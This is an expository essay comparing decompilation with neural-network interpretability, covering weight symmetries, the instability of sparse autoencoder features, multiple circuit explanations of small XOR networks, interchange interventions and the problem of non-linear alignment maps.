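The remaining standard is resemblance to the original source. Dramko and colleagues listed fidelity faults, the differences from the original that they judged made code harder to read. They counted a difference that didn't change behaviour only if the decompiled code was unlike normal C. Swapping the two branches of an *if* and reversing its condition, for example, was not a fault. Harrand and colleagues instead counted the changes needed to turn one program's syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure) into the other's, ignoring names. CFR's output needed about 5 changes per 100 nodes on average, and Dava's needed 16.

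Dramko and colleagues point out that the original source is not always readable either. In the Fibonacci program, the variable pprev is named as if it held the number before the previous one, but after each pass it holds the newest number. A decompiler that recovered this name would score well for resemblance to the original but mislead the reader.

Which decompiler ranks higher depends on the standard used. *SoK* compared eight methods on 500 C functions, compiled for nine types of processor with various settings. Agent4Decompile, which returns compiler and test errors to its language model for repair, passed the tests in 58% of cases, compared with 33% for SK2Decompile. But SK2Decompile's output was more similar to the original source text, scoring 0.42 compared with 0.25 for Agent4Decompile, on a scale where 1 is identical.

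Source that recompiles to the same bytes as the original program also behaves the same way, but it may not resemble the original source, as the Fibonacci program shows. Source that closely resembles the original can also behave differently. For example, replacing < with <= in the program's loop condition adds only one character, but makes the loop run one pass too many whenever the total equals the limit.

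### Mistakes and missing information

A decompiler's output can differ from the original source because the decompiler made a mistake or because the binary lacks the information needed to recover the original. One of Schulte and colleagues' near-matches has both kinds of difference. The original program prints the names of four American states in a loop, while the decompiled version uses four separate print statements. Compiled with optimisation, the two produce the same bytes, so no one could tell from the binary which the programmer wrote. The original also has a loop that prints each argument the user typed, but the decompiled version prints the program's own name each time. This second difference is a mistake, because the binary does contain the information needed to get it right.

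Let s′ be the decompiled source. It contains a mistake about behaviour if C(s′) and b give different results on some input. Anyone who has b can look for such an input without the original source. If C(s′) = b, there is no such input, and b gives no reason to reject s′. Decaf's get_shape behaves correctly but compiles to different bytes, so someone who knew the compiler and its settings could rule it out as the original text.

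Many failures in the Java study were plain mistakes. In one class, a method had an argument called server, and the class had a field with the same name. The programmer wrote the field as Bukkit.server to tell them apart, but the decompiler JADX shortened this to server, so the decompiled method changed its argument and never set the field. The bytecode uses different instructions for the two, so JADX could have told them apart. Procyon, another of the eight decompilers, failed on 528 of the 2,397 classes, but at least one of the eight succeeded on 93% of them. Harrand and colleagues built a tool that combines working pieces from different decompilers, and it handled 59 of the 157 classes on which all eight had failed.

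Native decompilers also differ in how many mistakes they make with the same information. In the same 25 C functions, Dramko and colleagues found 2 expressions that were not equivalent to the original in Ghidra's output, 9 in Hex-Rays's, 28 in RetDec's and 52 in angr's. Better rules could correct many of these mistakes but could not recover the variable names. The executable may not determine the types, but if a user supplies the right ones, a decompiler can work out many other details with certainty.

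Traditional decompilers often leave a visible mark where they could not recover something, such as Ghidra's "undefined4" for four bytes of unknown type. Language models tend to replace these marks with specific fields and types, which helps the code compile but can change what it does. On 291 functions from public C libraries, Liu and colleagues found that LLM4Decompile raised the share of Ghidra's output that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original on every generated input from 74% to 62%.

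Across the systems tested, compiled functions that contained a newly introduced field, type or function call behaved differently from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The inventions may not cause the mistakes, since harder functions may lead to more of both. But they do make the output harder to check, because a reader cannot see which details came from the binary. In get_shape, the division came from the binary and the columns and rows did not, but they look equally reliable in the code.

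## Splitting a network's state into variables

Every instruction that handles the variable i in the counting loop's bytecode refers to slot 1, so a decompiler can locate the variable even if it has to guess its name. Native code is harder to split into variables, because a program's memory is one long row of bytes. A reverse engineer has to decide which bytes belong together before working out what they mean.

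Olah thinks people who interpret neural networks face almost the same task. A weight determines how one activation affects a later one, so understanding what the weight does requires knowing what both activations represent. Similarly, the line of code y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. One layer of a language model may have thousands of activations, and the person interpreting it has to divide them into parts that can be understood separately.

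### Weight changes that alter nothing

The XOR network's output is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Swapping the two units changes the list of nine weights from 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1, 0. When both inputs are 1, the units now hold 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, and the output is (−2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 0, as before. The output stays the same for every input because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter.

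A layer of n hidden units has n! orderings. For 32 units, that is about 2.6 × 10³⁵. For the network with 512 hidden units that Beiser and colleagues reconstructed, the number has 1,167 digits.

The function max(0, x), which both hidden units use, has the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It allows another change that makes no difference to the output. For example,

2·ReLU(3x) = 6·ReLU(x)

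The expressions 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) both equal 30 when x is 5 and 0 when x is −5. In general, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. With c = 10, the second unit of the XOR network becomes max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), and the output becomes h₁ − 0.2h₂. This does not work for negative c, since ReLU(−5) is 0 but −ReLU(5) is −5. Because c can be any positive number, infinitely many lists of weights compute the same function, even with the units in a fixed order.

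### What a network's outputs reveal about its weights

Suppose the XOR network's inputs can be any numbers, and write s for x₁ + x₂. The output is 0 when s is below 0, s when it is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when it is above 1. A graph of the output has a fold at s = 0, where h₁ switches on and the slope rises by 1, and another at s = 1, where h₂ switches on and the slope falls by 2. Someone who could only query the network could find both folds and measure the changes in slope. Each change is a unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, so they would learn that the product for h₂ is −2, but not whether its weights are 1 and −2 or 10 and −0.2.

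*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed how to use such folds in networks with several layers. A later unit's fold bends where it crosses an earlier unit's fold, and how much it bends reveals the weight between the two units. Apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the folds determine the hidden layers' weights up to reordering and rescaling. The proof assumes that the folds of any two connected units cross, and that the network computes a different linear function on each side of every fold.

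Not every network meets these conditions. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. It proves that each of these architectures has at least one network whose function no other non-degenerate network computes, except those made by reordering and rescaling its units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends this to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Both results guarantee only that some networks in each architecture have this property.

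Other networks have hidden symmetries, a term used by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023). For example, if two units in successive layers are never on for the same input, a small change to the weight between them has no effect, because either the first unit outputs 0 or the second is off. Grigsby and colleagues tested 5,000 randomly initialised networks of each of several shapes. Among four-layer networks, 25% of those with five units per layer showed no hidden symmetries, compared with 66% of those with 15. With six layers, the figures were 1% and 5%. Removing spare units doesn't always solve the problem, since Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks in which every unit is necessary but some weights can still vary without changing the function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) resolves the general question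 of which changes preserve a network's function, including changes that span three or more layers.

### Relabelling an explanation

These results concern the step from a network's function to its weights, but an interpreter already has the weights. Let T be a change that reorders or rescales the units of a network with weights w. Any explanation of the original network becomes an explanation of the new one if the interpreter updates the mapping. After a swap, "the count is in h₁" becomes "the count is in h₂". After a rescaling by 10, it becomes "ten times the count is in h₁". One can undo T in the same way, so the two networks have equally many acceptable explanations:

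|E_S(T(w))| = |E_S(w)|

as long as the standard S does not itself depend on the order or scale of the units. If a network has several rival explanations, these symmetries are not the reason.

The symmetries show which details of the weights cannot matter, such as a unit's position in its layer or the size of its incoming weights taken alone. An interpreter who ranked units by the size of their incoming weights could get any ranking by rescaling the units first. Ranking them by incoming times outgoing weight would avoid this. An explanation also should not give a role to the exact value of a weight between two units that are never on together. Slot numbers in bytecode are similarly arbitrary, since a compiler could swap the slots of two local variables throughout a method without changing what the method computes.

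### Choosing directions

A single unit is only one candidate for a variable. Suppose that a layer passes two numbers, a and b, to a layer that adds them. One could rotate the axes and store these numbers instead:

p = 0.6a + 0.8b

q = −0.8a + 0.6b

The next layer would compute 1.4p − 0.2q, which equals a + b. For example, if a is 5 and b is 10, then p is 11 and q is 2, and the result is 15.4 − 0.4 = 15. The two networks behave identically, as they would with a rotation by any other angle. So nothing in the computation makes a and b better candidates for variables than p and q.

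This changes if the layer applies a ReLU to each number. Suppose a is 5 and b is −10. The ReLU leaves 5 and 0. In the rotated version, p is −5 and q is −10, so the ReLU leaves 0 and 0, and the 5 is lost. The ReLU makes the directions of the individual units special, and Olah calls such a set of directions a privileged basis. He compares this to processors operating on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, the ReLU makes training more likely to line features up with individual neurons.

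But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Language models also keep much of their state in a residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on the entries of this list one by one, so an interpreter has much the same freedom to choose variables there as with a and b. The interpreter therefore needs another criterion to distinguish features from arbitrary mixtures of them. Olah wants a definition of "feature" that includes a car detector but excludes a "car and cat" detector, and says one is surprisingly hard to find.

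### Sparse autoencoders

One popular criterion is sparsity, the assumption that only a few of a network's many features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that applies this criterion. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the SAE's dictionary and stay the same for every input. The coefficients f₁ to fₘ change with the input, and most are 0. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. They usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most, much as a decompiler's user might name a variable after seeing how the code uses it.

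A dictionary might contain the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (6, 8) then equals both 6d₁ + 8d₂ and 10d₃. An SAE should represent it as 10d₃, which uses one feature instead of two. Some SAEs learn to do this because training penalises the sum of the coefficients, which is 14 for 6d₁ + 8d₂ and 10 for 10d₃. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the k largest coefficients and set the rest to 0.

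Real dictionaries are much larger. A typical one for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 16,384 directions for activations of 768 numbers. Like other networks, an SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the network under study, so if SAEs find the variables that the network uses, changing the seed should not change the features.

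### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. Only the seed differed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

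The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

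*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* earlier reported that SAE training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work used smaller dictionaries and SAEs with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and they found more overlap between seeds in both cases.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also tried other SAE types, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. In the table below, "variance explained" measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations.

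| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The SAEs that reproduce the activations best tend to be less stable, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. The SAEs in the last two rows are equally accurate, yet the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable features as the other.

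Stability also depends on k, the number of features an SAE may use at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on 512-dimensional activations from a smaller Pythia model. Across three seeds, 64% of features appeared in every run when k was 64, 56% when k was 128, and only 3% when k was 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

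### Poor training or real ambiguity

SAEs, like decompilers, could disagree because of mistakes or missing information. Training can stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists, and different seeds can lead to different solutions of this kind. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to this, and they found that longer training increased the overlap between SAEs.

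Gerasimov and colleagues also found that some of the disagreement was avoidable. They pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for new SAEs. After a little more training, these SAEs reproduced the activations almost as well as ordinary ones and had more stable features. Longer training alone reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

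Few of the remaining unstable features reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace (a set of directions that includes every mixture of its members) in every run, so they were not just noise. The SAEs seemed to find the same subspace but divide it into different features, just as the same plane can be described with one pair of variables, a and b, or another pair, p and q.

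To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature they learned for the plane had about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. The features in the plane were underdetermined rather than indeterminate, because the researchers had chosen the 20 directions and so a right answer existed, even though the SAEs could not find it reliably. No one knows whether the unstable features of a real language model have a right answer in the same sense.

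An interpreter can avoid some of this ambiguity by claiming less. The claim that the network represents something in this plane may hold for every seed, even if the claim that it has a feature in this direction does not. Claiming less may also lose little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the SAEs affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

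### Changing the dictionary's size

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features of the larger SAEs were missing from the smaller ones. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally made it more accurate, so it had been missing information.

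Other features of the larger SAEs combined several features of the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with the single feature "blue square". Both descriptions are accurate, but training for sparsity favours the second because it uses fewer active features.

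Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of the large dictionaries. The second SAE broke the feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These breakdowns were only approximate, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model could still match a breakdown to the right feature from a choice of five 73% of the time.

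An explanation with separate variables for "blue" and "square" and one with a single variable for "blue square" could describe the same state at different levels of detail, which Méloux and colleagues would not count as a conflict. But the two explanations divide the state into different variables, and the activations alone do not show which of these variables the later layers use. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether a network has one correct set of features.

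### When features are unique

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on unique features too soon. They rely on a theorem about sparse sums. Write A for a dictionary, and f for a list of coefficients of which at most k are not 0. The dictionary meets the "spark condition" if different lists always produce different activations:

if Af = Af′, then f = f′

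Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both meet this condition and reproduce the same data exactly, using at most k features at a time. If the data include enough different combinations of features, then by the theorem the dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their features.

The three directions in the plane show why sparsity helps. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines, and no other three directions would fit the data. If two can be active together, sums of d₁ and d₂ fill the area between them, including the line along d₃. One could then replace d₃ with (0.8, 0.6) and still reproduce every activation exactly. The dictionary meets the spark condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because (6, 8) has two descriptions. The artificial features that Gerasimov and colleagues put in one plane fail the condition for the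 same reason, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time. A TopK SAE of the right size recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with a penalty. They used 50,000 examples, although the theorem's formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800, so fewer can be enough. For the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64, the same formula gives a number with 363 digits, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained each on a billion tokens. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for SAEs of that size. These SAEs also reproduce the activations only approximately, and no one knows the right number of features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 features for data that contained 800, its average similarity to the true features fell to 0.75, and the similarity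 between runs fell to 0.60.

On activations from Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs with different seeds. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, which is the share of features that pass a threshold rather than an average. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, took activations from a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Their average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group of features and 0.51 for the rarest.

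Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than those with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The disagreement may partly be because many features in Song and colleagues' penalised SAEs were rarely active, which lowered their average consistency.

Stable features do at least reflect something about the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although automatic methods could still find plausible descriptions for the features. But SAEs with different seeds all favour sparsity, so they could all learn a "blue square" feature from a network that handled colour and shape separately, and comparing the SAEs would not reveal the error.

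## Which algorithm a small network computes

An interpreter who has chosen a network's variables still has to work out how the network calculates one from another. Most networks allow far too many possible answers to check, so Méloux and colleagues used very small networks.

### Consistent mappings

In their definition, an explanation's mapping does more than place each of the algorithm's variables in a neuron or group of neurons. It also gives a rule for translating the activations there into a value of the variable. Write τ for the translation, N for one step of the network and A for the matching step of the algorithm. The mapping is consistent if

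τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)) for all activations h that the explanation covers

In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm.

For the XOR network with h₁, h₂ and y = h₁ − 2h₂, the algorithm "at least one, and not both" has a variable for "at least one", which the mapping places in h₁, and a variable for "both", which it places in h₂. If any value above 0.5 means yes, then when both inputs are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so both variables are yes and the algorithm returns no. The network outputs 2 − 2 = 0, which also means no. The mapping also holds for the other three combinations of inputs.

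Raising the cut-off for h₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 makes h₁ also mean "both". Both variables are then "no" for inputs 0, 0 and for inputs 0, 1, but the output is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. No algorithm can calculate the output from these two variables, so this mapping is not consistent.

### Interchange interventions

A neuron can track a variable without helping to produce the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests for this with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two, stores their sum at a location L, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, records the activations at L, and inserts them at L while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If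 the claim is right, L holds 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

This single result would not prove the claim. If L held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the swap would put 11 there, and the output would again be 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the activations from 4, 5 and 7 would distinguish the two claims, since the output would be 12 under the original claim and 13 under the alternative.

The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the recorded value is the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a variable is

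IIA = pairs of base and source for which network and algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs

XOR has four possible inputs, so each variable has 16 pairs. The score for "at least one" in h₁ depends on how we read the output. If the output must exactly equal the algorithm's 0 or 1, only 10 of the 16 pairs agree. The failures include the earlier intervention on h₁, which gave −1 instead of 0. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0, then −1 counts as 0 and all 16 pairs agree. The variable in h₂ also scores 16 out of 16 under this looser rule. The counting description passes under both rules, so it is the only description left under the exact rule but one of two left under the looser rule.

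### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways.

In one search, researchers first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, using a cut-off on its activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

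The other search began with algorithms, in this case two logical formulas for XOR. It tried placing each formula's intermediate steps in different sets of neurons and measured the IIA of each mapping. It found 159 mappings with a perfect score, not counting those contained in larger ones. Both formulas had perfect mappings.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of other sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Among networks where a search found anything, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The larger figures are underestimates, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

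Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a small network can have several explanations. When a network of fixed size had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear decrease after that.

Better training did not narrow the explanations to one. Training until the error was very small only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding random noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each remaining circuit had more interpretations, so the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Some networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate without any training, and these also had several explanations.

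Méloux and colleagues could not list every circuit in a larger network, but they could list those in the final layers of one. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by a narrow final part with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. The final part had 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. Combining any of these with the rest of the network gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits, although these differ only in the last few neurons.

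### One circuit read in two ways

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list individual explanations, two of which can be compared by hand. Both concern a circuit with two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q. In each neuron, the activation with one input on lies between the activations with none on and with both on, so a cut-off can go in either of two gaps. The neuron indicates "not both" if the cut-off is between the activations for one input and both, and "neither" if it is between those for none and one. For P, the two cut-offs are −0.003 and 0.321.

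Under one explanation, P represents "not both" and Q represents "neither". Under the other, these meanings are swapped. In each, a neuron in the second layer computes "if not both, then neither", which is false only when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. The output neuron reverses the result.

| Inputs | Not both | Neither | If not both, then neither | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
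| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both explanations use this table, so they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where its steps happen. They still imply different results for some interventions. Suppose both inputs are on, and P is set to the activation it has when only one input is on. If P means "not both", its value changes from 0 to 1, and the output should become 1. If P means "neither", its value stays 0, and the output should stay at 0.

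The results of the search that began with algorithms favour reading P as "neither". On the same network, that search found a perfect mapping with "not both" in Q and "at least one", the negation of "neither", in P, but none with the two swapped. It tested the whole network, though, and the circuit might respond differently when run alone. The search also found a perfect mapping with "at least one" in a third neuron, R, so interventions ruled out the swapped mapping but still left more than one possibility.

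### Rivals and artefacts of counting

Some of the explanations in these totals barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of the circuit with P and Q, but many of them use the same cut-offs and differ only in the name they give a gate. For example, when P means "not both" and Q means "neither", one interpretation describes a second-layer neuron as "P is off" and another as "P and Q are both off". These descriptions differ only when P is off and Q is on, which no input can produce, because P is off only when both inputs are on and Q is on only when neither is. Merging the interpretations that give every neuron the same value on every input reduces the 24 to 6.

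An intervention can create the impossible combination by taking P from one run and Q from another. The two descriptions then make different predictions, and at most one matches what the network does. A stricter standard would therefore rule out many of these alternatives without anyone having to decide whether they are the same.

The list of algorithms also contains near-duplicates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network, with 12 mappings between them. Two of the formulas were

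(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

They use the same neurons, and only the meanings of 0 and 1 are reversed. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so merging such pairs leaves 6 mappings. These two formulas work out the answer and then check again that at least one input is on. The extra check seems unnecessary, but a trained network may contain unnecessary steps, and the longer formula could then describe it better.

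Circuits can also overlap, since a perfect circuit may contain a smaller perfect one plus some idle connections. But the search for interpretations missed any gate spread over several neurons. The totals could therefore be higher or lower than the number of distinct explanations.

After all of these mergers, the explanations still differ on whether "at least one" is located in neuron P or neuron R, which is a real conflict by Méloux and colleagues' definition. The network may keep the information in both neurons, in which case each explanation is incomplete instead of wrong.

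A network's architecture fixes the arithmetic on its activations but not which activations mean "yes", so a reader has to choose the cut-offs. A reader of Java bytecode has no such choice to make, because the virtual machine's specification fixes what the iadd instruction does with the numbers on the stack.

### Putnam's rock

Even these large totals count only mappings with one neuron for each gate and one cut-off for each neuron. Philosophers have long debated what happens when mappings are less restricted. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

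Take a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define the mapping as follows:

A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any other sequence of states. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

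Chalmers replies that a system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rules in other circumstances. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include. The machine may also have rules for states C and D, which never occurred, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states. The same objection applies to Searle's wall.

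Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that any such system implements the sequence of states a machine goes through during one run of a program. This claim matters less for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun a network on other inputs. Interchange interventions test what a network would have done if its internal activations had been different, so an explanation with perfect IIA already meets a version of Chalmers's requirement.

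Chalmers found that the requirement is not enough, however. Suppose one machine takes in numbers, keeps a record of them, and always outputs 0, while a second machine checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the answer. The first machine's record determines which state the prime checker would have reached, so a mapping can translate each possible record into that state. If the first machine also has a dial with enough positions to stand for different starting states, it follows all the prime checker's rules under this mapping, including for inputs it never received. By this standard it implements the prime checker, although the mapping does all the checking.

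Chalmers therefore also requires the machine's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. This rules out the trick in practice, because to imitate a machine with three parts, each region would need a record of all three. The records would triple in length at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps.

A system can still implement more than one machine under this definition. Chalmers accepts this, since a computer can run several programs at once, and an observer cannot make a description true by choosing it. Shagrir considers such multiple implementation a serious problem for the view that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind.

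### Matching any network to any algorithm

Chalmers's last requirement is hard to apply to neural networks because a network often spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as the same number of new coordinates without losing information. The algorithm's variables then correspond to separate groups of coordinates instead of separate groups of neurons. Researchers intervene by converting the activations to the new coordinates, replacing the values of some, and converting back.

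Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect IIA. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do
- every layer has different activations for different inputs
- for every layer, some activations would produce each possible output
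- the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables to fit in order
- the network gives the right answers.

Because activations must differ for every input, each layer is a record of the input, like the one in Chalmers's example. The map can identify the input from the activations, compute any variable the algorithm needs, and store it in a coordinate.

A small case shows how. Suppose that a layer just holds a copy of the two inputs, (x₁, x₂), and the XOR network follows it. Someone claims that this layer has already computed "at least one", and proposes a map with these values:

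| Activations in the layer | New coordinates | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0.1) | 0 |

The first new coordinate is 1 exactly when at least one input is on. The last two rows never occur in ordinary use, but swaps can produce them. For example, if both inputs are on in the base and off in the source, the swap changes the base's coordinates from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The map converts these back to (−1, 0), for which the network outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. The network matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and source, so "at least one" has a perfect IIA in a layer that has computed nothing. The map computed the variable, and it assigned the impossible combinations to activations that happened to give the right output.

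The theorem shows only that such maps exist, and a researcher still has to find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured the IIA on new examples. In one task, the network is given two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, the IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the results for the separate pairs are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, made from small neural networks, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The evidence about where the variables are stored therefore depended on the kind of map.

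The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm they tested for has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% even on models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, so the problem is broader in practice than the theorem proves.

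Complex maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small. In the language experiment, maps trained on one set of names also did badly on another. A map that had found a variable the model uses should work for any name, so this failure is a sign that the maps had learned particular cases.

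### Why linear maps?

If unrestricted maps make the test trivial, an obvious solution is to allow only simple maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. In the notation used earlier, the class is part of the standard S, and a larger class can only add explanations to E_S(w).

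Most researchers permit only linear maps, partly because each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily respond to a variable that lies along a direction. Linear maps have also worked in experiments. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs, in which no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation did. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiment, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the IIA of the most complex maps was almost perfect throughout.

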